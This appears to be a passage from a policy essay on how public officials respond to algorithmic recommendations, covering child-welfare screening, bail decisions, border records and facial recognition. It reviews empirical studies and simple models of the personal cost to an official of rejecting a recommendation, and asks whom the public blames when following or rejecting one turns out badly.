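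Sometimes an officer who notices an error has no workable way to report it. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced its border control information platform with Helios. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that staff could no longer count on a dedicated team to correct errors in real time, and could not amend records themselves. They also had no dedicated system for reporting mistakes, and the Home Office had told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify whose record needed correcting. In the first ten days they sent 87 requests to the old correction team, which could not change records in Helios.

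In the Helios case, which concerned inaccurate records, the Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have reported errors because they did not know how. A manager who counted the successful corrections would have seen very few and might have concluded that the data were good. An agency should therefore be careful about treating silence as agreement. The ICO did not examine whether staff felt pressure to act on the inaccurate records.

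### Monitoring and sign-off

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have described pressure from their organisation more directly. When someone phones the county to report possible child abuse or neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses public records to produce a score from 1 to 20. A call screener considers the score along with the caller's account and recommends whether to investigate the family. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed these workers and their supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They found that organisational pressures and incentives were among the influences on how far workers relied on the score, and that some workers felt they should not disagree with it too often.

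A worker who thinks someone will hold a high number of rejections against her has a reason to limit them. She might reject the score only when she is sure it is wrong, and accept it even when she seriously doubts it. A monthly count of rejections may be enough to cause this, even if her manager never comments on a particular case and has no limit in mind.

Such a count can also misrepresent what the worker thinks. The Allegheny tool predicts how likely the county is to remove a child from home within two years, while call screeners mostly care whether the child is in danger now. Kawakami and colleagues found that workers knew about this mismatch. A call screener can believe that a family will eventually have serious trouble and still see no reason to investigate today's call about a messy kitchen. Her decision is counted as a rejection of the recommendation, even though she may agree with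 the prediction.

The study relies on what workers said and did at a single agency, and it can't show how many decisions they would have made differently without the monitoring. Their accounts are still better evidence of pressure than an acceptance rate, because they describe why workers accepted a score.

For the highest scores, the county also makes investigation the default and requires a call screener to get a supervisor's approval before closing the report without one. Asking for approval adds a conversation and perhaps a wait, and she may worry about looking foolish. But approval can also make it easier to reject the recommendation, because if the child later comes to harm, she can show that a more senior person agreed with her. Call screeners may reject more recommendations when a supervisor asks good questions and sometimes approves than when they fill in a form that nobody reads.

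### Being the only one who disagreed

An officer who follows a bad recommendation shares responsibility with her agency, which chose the system and told her to use it, but if she rejects a good one, she may be the only person in the chain who made that mistake. The deviation penalty is the extra personal harm an officer expects if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. It can include a disciplinary inquiry, a damaged reputation among colleagues or her photograph in the newspaper.

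The Polish clerks may have feared such a penalty even though no supervisor had ever imposed one. Their supervisors could have been reasonable but never said how they would react. An agency that wants officers to use their judgement may have to tell them what will happen if they reject a recommendation in good faith and the outcome is bad, so they don't have to guess.

Evidence from British policing is mixed. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six trials of live facial recognition for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. An operator judged whether each match was credible, and officers nearby could then stop the person. Of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray could analyse, operators considered 26 credible. Officers lost four of those people in the crowd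 and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 had been misidentified.

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers treated a match as a reason to act unless they had a reason not to. The way the trials were set up probably encouraged this. The police had put a team on the street to stop people the cameras picked out, and an officer who let them all walk past would have had few results to report. Even so, the operators rejected 16 of the 42 matches, or 38 percent, though they still approved too many.

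Another British officer, interviewed for *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing* (Babuta and Oswald, 2019), described a more relaxed attitude, saying that colleagues often disagreed with their force's algorithm and that this was welcome. One interview doesn't show how common that attitude is. But if managers do share it, they will take a high rejection rate as a sign that officers are thinking, and officers will have less reason to hide their doubts.

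### Does a high acceptance rate prove pressure?

A high acceptance rate does not prove that officers have no real choice, because it has at least three other possible causes. Campaigners often treat it as proof, and Wagner comes close to this in one of his seven criteria for quasi-automation. He considers it highly likely that a person's agency is insufficient if she only very rarely disagrees with the machine. His other criteria concern her working conditions, such as her time, training and information, which are more reliable signs.

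If the system is accurate, a careful officer will usually agree with it. An officer may also agree because she has automation bias and fails to look for contrary evidence, or she may reach the same answer without giving the recommendation any weight.

When most cases have the same answer, an officer and an algorithm can agree often even if neither influences the other. Suppose a fraud system recommends paying 95 percent of benefit claims, and a caseworker who never sees the recommendations also pays 95 percent. Even if their choices are unrelated, both will favor paying in 90.25 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.95) and refusing in 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05), so they will agree 90.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent acceptance rate for Spain's VioGén is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of pressure, even setting aside the restriction on lowering scores.

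The four explanations do lead to different predictions about what officers will do if the recommendation is faulty or if rejecting it becomes easier.

| Why the officer usually agrees | If a recommendation is faulty | If rejecting takes less effort |
|---|---|---|
| The system is accurate | She rejects it if she can see the fault | Little change |
| She reaches the same answer independently | She usually rejects it | Little change |
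| Automation bias | She accepts it without noticing the fault | Little change |
| Informal pressure | She may notice the fault and accept it anyway | She rejects more recommendations |

In practice the causes overlap. An officer with 12 seconds for each traveller may stop looking for contrary evidence because she has no time, and after a few months this may become a habit. Giving her more time might then have little effect at first, even though a lack of time caused the problem.

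### Testing for automation bias

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested one of the rival explanations, that people have a special tendency to defer to machines. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made a hypothetical decision about which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They received a prediction of how well each teacher would perform, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that conflicted with it. If people do tend to defer to machines, participants should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

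They didn't in either the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice selectively. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They too followed the algorithm no more than the human expert, and this time the stereotype made no detectable difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

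These experiments are evidence against the idea that public officials automatically trust a computer more than a person. They compared the same advice from two sources, so officials may still trust both too much. The participants also had none of the pressures described above, such as a queue or a manager counting their rejections, and no real teacher would lose a job over their decisions. If officials at work accept far more recommendations than people in such experiments, their working conditions are a plausible explanation, but a study would have to vary those conditions to confirm it.

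### When the scores were wrong

A technical fault in Allegheny County created conditions close to the test in the middle column of the table. After the county introduced its screening tool, the fault caused the system to show incorrect scores for some calls, and the workers did not know. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the workers' decisions on calls with faulty scores and calls with correct ones.

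The workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they did pay attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score that misstated the risk, so they could not have been simply copying the number. This held even for high scores, where workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a report without an investigation but still rejected many of the faulty recommendations.

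The Allegheny call screeners had heard about each family and could look at county records, so a score of 19 for a family with no worrying history might have seemed strange to them. The invented border officer, who sees only a score of 82 and a driver giving ordinary answers, would be much less likely to spot a faulty score. The Allegheny result therefore supports giving officers independent information, but it is little evidence of what happens when they have none. The comparison also relied on an accident rather than random assignment, so the calls with faulty scores may have been easier to judge than the others.

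*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined the same county. It estimated that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. So although some staff in the county felt pressure to agree with the algorithm, workers still disagreed often enough to cut the gap by more than half.

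These findings are compatible with the interviews. The faulty scores date from the tool's first years, and Kawakami and colleagues spoke to workers later, so pressure may have grown in between. Or the pressure may have existed throughout but affected only doubtful cases, where a worker would not think a disagreement worth defending. A study of all rejections could easily miss an effect limited to those cases.

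### Changing the answers instead

Officers sometimes avoid an unwanted recommendation by changing what they enter into the software. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months studying a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest for *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*. Caseworkers had to rate children's needs on a standard assessment, and an algorithm used the ratings to set the payments for foster parents. Some caseworkers adjusted their ratings to raise the payment because they feared a badly paid placement would break down.

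The agency's records showed that these caseworkers had accepted the algorithm's result, but they had decided on the result first and then chosen the answers that would produce it. An acceptance rate of nearly 100 percent could therefore hide a good deal of disagreement wherever officers supply the input, as they do in VioGén and did in the Polish job centres. Worse, it could hide false information about the children, which would mislead anyone who later studied the ratings.

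The Midwestern caseworkers had an incentive to change an answer because that was easier than challenging the formula. Border officers who receive a finished score can't do this, so they can only follow the recommendation or reject it openly. If the pressure to accept is strong, researchers would have to ask them privately to learn what they really think.

### When the cost decides

A simple calculation shows how a right to reject can lose its practical effect. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong. She bears a loss of *F* if she follows a wrong recommendation and *R* if she rejects a correct one. The deviation penalty is *R* − *F*. Each rejection also takes extra effort, *c*, whether or not she is right, such as more typing or a talk with her supervisor.

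If she considered only the consequences for herself, she would reject a recommendation when *pF* > (1 − *p*)*R* + *c*, or equivalently when *p* > (*R* + *c*) / (*F* + *R*).

Suppose that wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a recommendation would cause the officer 10 units of trouble, and that rejecting takes no extra effort. She should then reject any recommendation that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken rejection would cause 40 units of trouble instead, she needs to be more than 80 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong. Paperwork that adds 5 units to every rejection raises that to 90 percent. If the paperwork adds more than 10 units, it is more trouble than a mistaken acceptance, so she will accept the recommendation even when she is certain that it is wrong.

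The numbers are invented, but the last case describes the point at which pressure, rather than the law, determines the decision. The rule still lets the officer reject the recommendation, and she may know that, but the consequences she would face for rejecting it have settled her choice before she looks at the evidence.

Paperwork affects officers' decisions most when they would face little penalty for following a wrong recommendation. That is often the case when nobody will discover the mistake, as with a needless detention, or when the person harmed has little chance of complaining. *F* is then close to zero, and having to write a short explanation for a rejection may be enough to make the officer accept. The same requirement would matter much less to an officer who expected a serious inquiry into every wrongful acceptance.

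Most officers also care about the people whose cases they decide. A caseworker who believes that a removal would send someone into danger might write any number of explanations to prevent it. In the calculation, her conscience adds to *F*. An agency that makes rejection burdensome relies on that conscience to outweigh the burden, which is most likely to fail in routine cases where the harm seems modest and the caseworker is tired.

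A British court can deal fairly easily with a written order to accept every recommendation, because of the rule against fettering discretion. Informal pressure is harder to challenge because there may be no order to cancel. The Home Office can truthfully say that it encourages rejections, while a caseworker with 40 cases left accepts a return she has doubts about because she doesn't have time to write the explanation a rejection requires. The migrant could hardly prove this, since a one-click acceptance leaves no written reasons.

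## How much does the fear of deviating change decisions?

Interviews can show that officers feel pressure to agree with an algorithm, but not how many decisions that pressure changes. The best evidence on that comes from American bail courts, where judges make thousands of similar decisions and the court records each one. In Kentucky, a recommendation to release people without money bail changed the decision for about five or six in every 100 borderline defendants, even though most judges already knew how risky the defendants were. It is less certain how much of that change came from fear of blame. A study of another court suggests that many judges would do better if they followed the algorithm more often.

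### How a penalty moves the threshold

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives a simple model of what an official would decide if she cared only about getting the case right, which provides a baseline for judging the effect of fear of blame. The official chooses between a safe action, such as detaining a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing him. Society bears a loss of *c1* if she detains someone who would have done no harm, and a loss of *c2* if she releases someone who then commits a crime or misses a court date.

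If the chance of harm is *p*, the expected loss is *p* × *c2* from releasing the defendant and (1 − *p*) × *c1* from detaining him. Release is therefore the better choice as long as *p* is no higher than *c1* / (*c1* + *c2*). If a wrongful release is three times as bad as a needless detention (*c1* = 1 and *c2* = 3), the official should release anyone whose risk is 25 percent or less.

Now suppose an algorithm recommends detention. If the official releases the defendant anyway and he does harm, she also faces a deviation penalty, *D*, which is a personal loss such as an inquiry, hostile press or a lost election. This raises her loss from a wrongful release to *c2* + *D*, so her threshold falls to *c1* / (*c1* + *c2* + *D*). With a penalty of 4, the threshold is one in eight, or 12.5 percent.

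Suppose an official considers everything, including the recommendation, and puts a defendant's risk at 20 percent. The average loss to society is 0.6 if she releases him and 0.8 if she detains him, so she should release him. But her own loss from a wrongful release would be 7 rather than 3, which raises her average loss from releasing him to 1.4, so she detains him even though she has judged his risk correctly.

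The penalty changes the decision only for defendants whose risk is between 12.5 and 25 percent. Its effect on a whole court therefore depends on how many defendants fall in that range. It also has no effect on an official who is certain that the defendant is harmless, because she doesn't expect to be wrong.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed burden, *d*, for every rejection, such as paperwork. It lowers the threshold to (*c1* − *d*) / (*c1* + *c2*). If the official dislikes the paperwork half as much as detaining someone needlessly, her threshold falls to 12.5 percent, the same as with a penalty of 4.

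The penalty may also exist only in the official's mind. Psychologists have found that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. An official may treat the recommended action as her starting point and count any bad result of departing from it as a loss. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this produces the same formula. A penalty of 4 corresponds to weighing losses about 2.3 times as heavily as gains. An agency that promised never to punish an honest mistake might remove only part of the pressure to follow the recommendation.

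### What the penalty costs everyone else

In the paper's main example, the official and the algorithm each have one clue about the defendant, a number between 0 and 1. The two clues are independent, and every value is equally likely. The defendant will do harm if the clues add up to 1 or more, so one clue is not normally enough to tell whether he will. The official doesn't see the algorithm's clue, only its recommendation, which is to detain if the clue is above 0.5 and to release otherwise.

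The figures below show the average loss to society, excluding the official's own trouble, with the same costs of 1 and 3.

| Situation | Average loss per case |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.375 |
| Recommendation, no penalty | 0.1875 |
| Recommendation, penalty of 4 for a wrongful release against it | 0.195 |
| Recommendation, unlimited penalty for a wrongful release against it | 0.219 |
| Recommendation, unlimited penalty for any wrongful rejection | 0.5 |

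The recommendation halves the loss, and a penalty of 4 undoes only about 4 percent of that benefit. The average effect is small because the penalty changes few decisions. Under the penalty, the official releases one in 16 of the defendants whom the algorithm recommends detaining, instead of one in eight. But about 81 percent of the people she detains because of the penalty would have done no harm. An evaluation of average results alone could easily miss them.

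In the last row, the recommendation makes the result worse than having none. The official follows it every time, so her own clue no longer affects the decision. If the algorithm instead recommended detention whenever its clue was above 0.25, the loss would fall to 0.375. This is the same loss as without an algorithm, because the two clues are equally informative and the official still uses only one.

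When the official knows much more than the algorithm, a better cut-off may not be enough. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, with strong penalties, any recommendation does more harm than good in some situations. Suppose a caseworker would be right in 90 percent of cases on her own and the algorithm in 60 percent. She could ignore its advice and lose nothing if there were no penalty for deviating, but a large enough penalty makes her follow it, and she is then right in only 60 percent of cases.

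### Kentucky introduces a recommendation

The model does not determine how large *D* is in a real court. It is hard to measure because courts usually introduce an algorithm's predictions and recommendations together, so a change in judges' decisions could come from either. Kentucky introduced them at different times, so Albright (2025) could estimate the effect of the recommendation separately in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

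After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and got a decision within a few minutes. The employee could also mention the defendant's risk level, which came from a checklist that gave up to 24 points for factors such as pending charges and missed court dates. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges heard the level but not the points.

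A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason over the phone, such as "flight risk". About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk and so fell under the recommendation, but judges had previously released defendants without money bail in only 32 percent of cases.

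Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 percent. There was no similar increase for high-risk defendants. Judges still often departed from the recommendation, demanding money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Those with 13 points had nearly the same record as those with 14, but after June 2011 only those with 13 had a recommendation. They also had the label "moderate" instead of "high" and were less likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so she measured how much the gap in decisions between the two groups grew once the recommendations began.

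| Cut-off | Who gets the recommendation after June 2011 | Gap in lenient decisions before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate / high risk | Only defendants below the cut-off | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low / moderate risk | Defendants on both sides | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points might come from judges who were considering it for the first time. The lower row shows the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides, so any change there should come from the risk label. The gap there before the law was about 80 percent of the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases.

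After allowing for the other 20 percent, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges were lenient to only 16 percent of defendants just above the cut-off, so this is an increase of 30 to 40 percent. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), based on the September 2024 draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reported an increase of 50 percent, and another earlier draft gave 40 percent. The latest range is the best available, but it is less exact than it looks because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law and the range does not include sampling error.

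Another check looked only at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points. The judge could tell immediately that these defendants were low risk, so the label gave the judge no new information. The share of lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

### Was it fear of blame?

Albright thinks the recommendation made leniency safer for judges, because they could now blame the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Suppose a judge personally dreads a wrongful release so much that she treats it as 9 times as bad as a wrongful detention, rather than 3 times as in the earlier example. She will release only people whose risk is 10 percent or less. If a recommendation to release lowers the ratio to 3, she will release people whose risk is as high as 25 percent.

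The Kentucky results count against the simplest alternative explanation, that recommendations only pass on a prediction. Most judges already had the prediction, and their decisions still changed. But this does not prove that fear of blame caused the change. Some judges may have complied out of duty because they felt the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Others may have been in a hurry and taken the option that required no reason.

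A recommendation can also convey information to a judge who already knows the risk level. "Moderate" did not correspond to any stated probability, so a judge who learned that the legislature wanted moderate-risk defendants released might reasonably have concluded that they were less dangerous than she had assumed. This reasoning is less convincing for defendants with no points, whom she already knew to be low risk.

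Court records show what judges decided but not why, so researchers cannot use them to separate these motives. A better test would compare judges who had more to fear with judges who had less. If Albright is right, judges about to retire should have responded less to the recommendation than judges hoping to keep their jobs.

Even if she is right, Kentucky is evidence only of protection for following a recommendation. No judge there received a recommendation to detain, so none could get into trouble for releasing someone against one. Albright expects the pressure to work in that direction too, and gives examples. After the Wisconsin parade killings, critics complained that the low bail did not fit the suspect's risk assessment. A school therapist worried about ignoring an algorithm's warning told a reporter, "you're just going to let them go?" These examples make the deviation penalty plausible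 but don't show how large it is.

Albright also discusses two other studies. David Hausman found that the US immigration enforcement agency released half as many people after it removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, the actual sentence tended to move in the same direction. The mistake contained no information about the offender, but a judge who didn't notice it may have thought the recommended sentence was correct.

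### Judges before an election

Elections come closer to testing the effect of fear, because they increase scrutiny of judges without changing the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon after the election.

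Trust in the software does not easily explain the timing, because an algorithm does not become more accurate in the weeks before an election. The judges were almost certainly responding to voters, but they may have feared releasing a dangerous person rather than contradicting an algorithm. To separate the two fears, we would need to know whether the same judges also became harsher towards defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

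Another study by the same economists suggests that fear can push judges away from an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined what bail judges did after hearing a case in which someone already on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, the judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points. Most of the drop was among low-risk defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. A judge worried mainly about contradicting the algorithm would have had no reason to detain more of these defendants.

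Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to vivid news. The judges had usually not released the violent defendant themselves, so fear of blame may have played little part. Either way, a frightening event made judges more severe and less likely to follow the software. This makes it more likely that their behaviour before elections also partly reflected general severity.

### Taking advice to share the blame

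In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch report an online experiment that varied whether managers could share the blame for a decision. Experienced managers forecast sales after receiving advice from either a human marketing expert or an AI system. In some versions the adviser was "blamable", meaning that the managers' superiors would think highly enough of the adviser that the managers could shift responsibility to it after a bad forecast.

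When managers could share responsibility, they used the advice partly to protect themselves; otherwise, they concentrated on making an accurate forecast. They preferred to share responsibility with a human expert unless they found the AI easy to deal with, or "socially competent," as Aschauer and colleagues describe it.

Because a risk score has no social skills, this evidence suggests that it may protect an officer from blame less than a colleague's advice would. In Kentucky, however, judges could point to the legislature that had made the recommendation as well as to a checklist. An officer whose agency orders her to use a system may similarly hope to share the blame with the agency.

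Aschauer and colleagues cite earlier research by Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin, who found that forecasters made fewer and smaller changes to a computer's forecast when they had to explain the changes in writing. This supports the suspicion that requiring a written explanation, as Britain's Home Office does, can discourage rejections, though a business forecaster can adjust a figure by 3 percent, while a caseworker usually has to accept or reject a recommendation.

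Blame is also easier to study in sales forecasting than in bail decisions. Actual sales eventually show whether a forecast was too high or too low, so a manager risks criticism for either mistake, whereas a judge is rarely criticized for detaining someone needlessly. People can follow advice closely without thinking about blame. In experiments cited by McLaughlin and Spiess, participants stayed closer to an algorithm's advice when they saw it before forming their own opinion than when they saw it afterwards.

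### Would more obedience be so bad?

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the official has useful information of her own and weighs it correctly. If so, any pressure that stops her from using it makes decisions worse. But a judge who thinks she can recognise a dangerous man by his manner may be wrong, and may only be adding random error to her decisions. A penalty that discourages her from acting on that impression could then prevent crimes and spare harmless people from jail.

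Angelova and colleagues have the best evidence that this happens. They studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges could reject the algorithm's recommendations, and did so in 54 percent of cases where it recommended detention and 12 percent where it recommended release. Some judges who rejected detention did so only partly, because a defendant counted as released if the judge set money bail and he paid it.

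The researchers looked at how often released defendants missed court or faced a new arrest. They compared each judge's result with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of people. They had to estimate the outcomes for detained defendants. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, depending on the shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The outcomes under the most lenient judges are therefore a good guide to what would have happened if the strict ones had released more people.

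By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion. About 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Of the defendants they released, 15.9 percent missed court or faced a new arrest. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the court had released everyone. The judges were apparently detaining people who were, on average, less risky than those they released.

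The 90 percent figure barely changes when the researchers weight each kind of misconduct by its harm to society, so the judges were not simply accepting missed court dates to prevent serious crimes. The judges also can't easily reply that they had other aims, because the law in that city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. An agency could reasonably conclude that most of these judges should defer to the algorithm more often.

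Pressure can also improve decisions when officials are competent but have the wrong priorities. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if an official and the system's designer disagree about how bad each kind of error is, pressure to follow the recommendation may bring her decisions closer to what the designer wants. The Kentucky legislature, for example, thought judges required money bail too often, and its recommendation made them do so less.

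### Why a penalty is a poor remedy

A deviation penalty would correct only some of the mistakes in the mid-Atlantic court. Officials have most reason to fear a penalty for releasing someone against a recommendation to detain. But the algorithm recommended release in about 84 percent of cases, and judges rejected 12 percent of those recommendations. These rejections, in which the judge was stricter than the algorithm, made up slightly more than half of the total. A judge who fears only a wrongful release would have no reason to stop making them.

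The penalty would also reduce the number of people released, whereas the comparison between the judges and the algorithm measures how much decisions could improve at the same release rate. The election study gives some idea of the effect of extra fear. Judges followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote, but Angelova and colleagues found little change in pretrial misconduct.

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, so penalizing all judges for rejecting recommendations would discourage some good rejections. A supervisor could not have identified these judges by counting rejections, because they rejected recommendations about as often as the others did. Both groups also rejected recommendations for defendants who were similar on the factors the algorithm used. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the better judges made better use of information the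 algorithm did not have.

A survey of 28 of the judges suggests what that information was. The better judges reported giving more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug or alcohol problems and ability to pay, and the others to demographic factors, especially race. In the court records, the weaker judges were more likely to set money bail, while the better ones more often required treatment or supervision. After a violent arrest in an unrelated case, the weaker judges became stricter and the better judges hardly changed. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience and legal training made no detectable difference.

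In the model, a penalty eliminates the rejections an official is least sure about. This helps if confident officials are usually right. But a judge who is confidently wrong about the importance of an out-of-state address will keep rejecting recommendations, while a careful colleague with a real but modest doubt will follow them. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding the recommendation in doubtful cases, which would leave the careful judge free to use what she knows.

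The mid-Atlantic judges also had unusually little chance to learn anything the algorithm had missed. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who often rejected faulty scores, had heard a caller describe the family. A Spanish police officer who interviews a frightened woman and photographs her injuries also knows things that her answers on a form may not convey. The finding that 90 percent of judges did worse than an algorithm is therefore weak evidence about these officers, and pressuring them to comply would risk losing more useful information than pressuring the judges would.

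## Whom do observers blame when the outcome is bad?

Juries may blame officials more for rejecting a recommendation than for following it, as some officials expect, but the public may not. In American surveys, people blamed a judge about equally for a fatal mistake whether the judge had followed an algorithm or overruled it. Mock jurors in malpractice cases were harsher on doctors who had rejected correct advice. In both settings, following bad advice reduced blame little or not at all compared with having no advice. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment about police officers, caseworkers or border officers.

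### A judge, an algorithm and a drunk driver

The legal scholar Harry Surden argued in 2021 that a risk score protects a judge who follows it and helps the critics of one who doesn't. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public assigns blame this way.

Everyone in their first experiment read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone. In six others the judge had advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The advice was either probation, which the judge followed, or prison, which the judge rejected. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much they blamed the judge. The researchers used two samples representative of the US population, one of 923 people who had passed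 attention checks and one of 1,842 people from a University of Chicago survey panel.

Participants blamed the judge more when an algorithm was involved than when the judge decided alone. Converted to a 100-point scale, blame was about 9 points higher when the judge followed the algorithm and about 6 points higher when the judge rejected it. The difference between those two increases could be due to chance. The probation officer's advice had much the same effect as the algorithm's. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less.

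Ozer and colleagues preregistered three predictions. They expected that following an algorithm would reduce blame and rejecting it would increase blame, that following a probation officer would reduce blame about as much, and that following both would reduce it most. None of these choices reduced the judge's blame. Blame rose when the judge rejected the algorithm's recommendation, as predicted, but it rose at least as much when the judge followed it.

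The deviation penalty in this experiment was therefore about minus 3 points, or effectively zero. All the differences were small, and none detectably changed whether people said they would vote for the judge.

### Why following did not help

The researchers repeated the test in March 2022 with a third representative sample, keeping only the judge who decided alone, the judge who followed the algorithm and the judge who rejected it. Blame was again slightly higher in both algorithm versions, but this time neither increase was statistically significant. The analysis covered 1,423 people, about 40 percent of those who took part, because the rest had failed an attention check. People who hear about a real case on the news probably pay less attention than those who passed.

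The answers in this second experiment did not support one possible explanation, that people expect a judge with an algorithm to be more accurate and so are angrier about a mistake. Trust in experts mattered more. When the judge rejected the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33 percent more than those who trusted them least. Rejecting the algorithm brought more blame than deciding alone only at the highest levels of trust, and few participants trusted experts that much. Many of the others apparently thought that a judge was entitled to ignore a computer.

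Some participants also thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had not done the job. In their comments, they stressed that judges should use their own judgement, since "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this attitude accounts for about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm. The effect is very small, so this share is only about 2 points out of 100, and they warn that the estimate is not very robust.

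The paradox in their title seems to be that officials adopt algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions, but an official who relies on one may look as if she has given up the responsibility people expect her to exercise. Albright believes Kentucky's judges became more lenient because they thought a recommendation would protect them from blame. If so, they may have overestimated the protection. But their recommendation came from the legislature, and the public might treat that differently from a computer's output.

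Despite these results, a judge still has reasons to follow a recommendation to detain. Ozer and colleagues compared only ways a judge could wrongly release someone, and detaining the person is safer for the judge than any of those.

### Doctors who reject an AI's dose

Researchers have studied doctors in more detail. Tobia and colleagues asked American adults to judge a doctor whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses for ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or an unusual dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Higher ratings meant less liability.

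Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, German adults and German doctors. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| AI's recommendation and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
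|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Participants analysed | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |

Among doctors who gave the standard dose, the 2020 rating was 5.77 if the AI had agreed and 4.55 if it had not, a drop of 1.22. Among those who gave the unusual dose, the rating also fell by 1.22 when the AI disagreed, from 5.09 to 3.87. Giving the unusual dose instead of the standard one lowered the rating by only 0.68. Participants therefore cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether the treatment was standard, although standard treatment matters most in the legal scholars' account of malpractice law.

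By 2023 the penalty for rejecting the AI had fallen to 0.42 among American adults, about a third of its earlier size. Neither study can explain the fall, but part of the reason may be that many people had used ChatGPT by then and had seen an AI make mistakes. The penalty among German adults was about 0.2.

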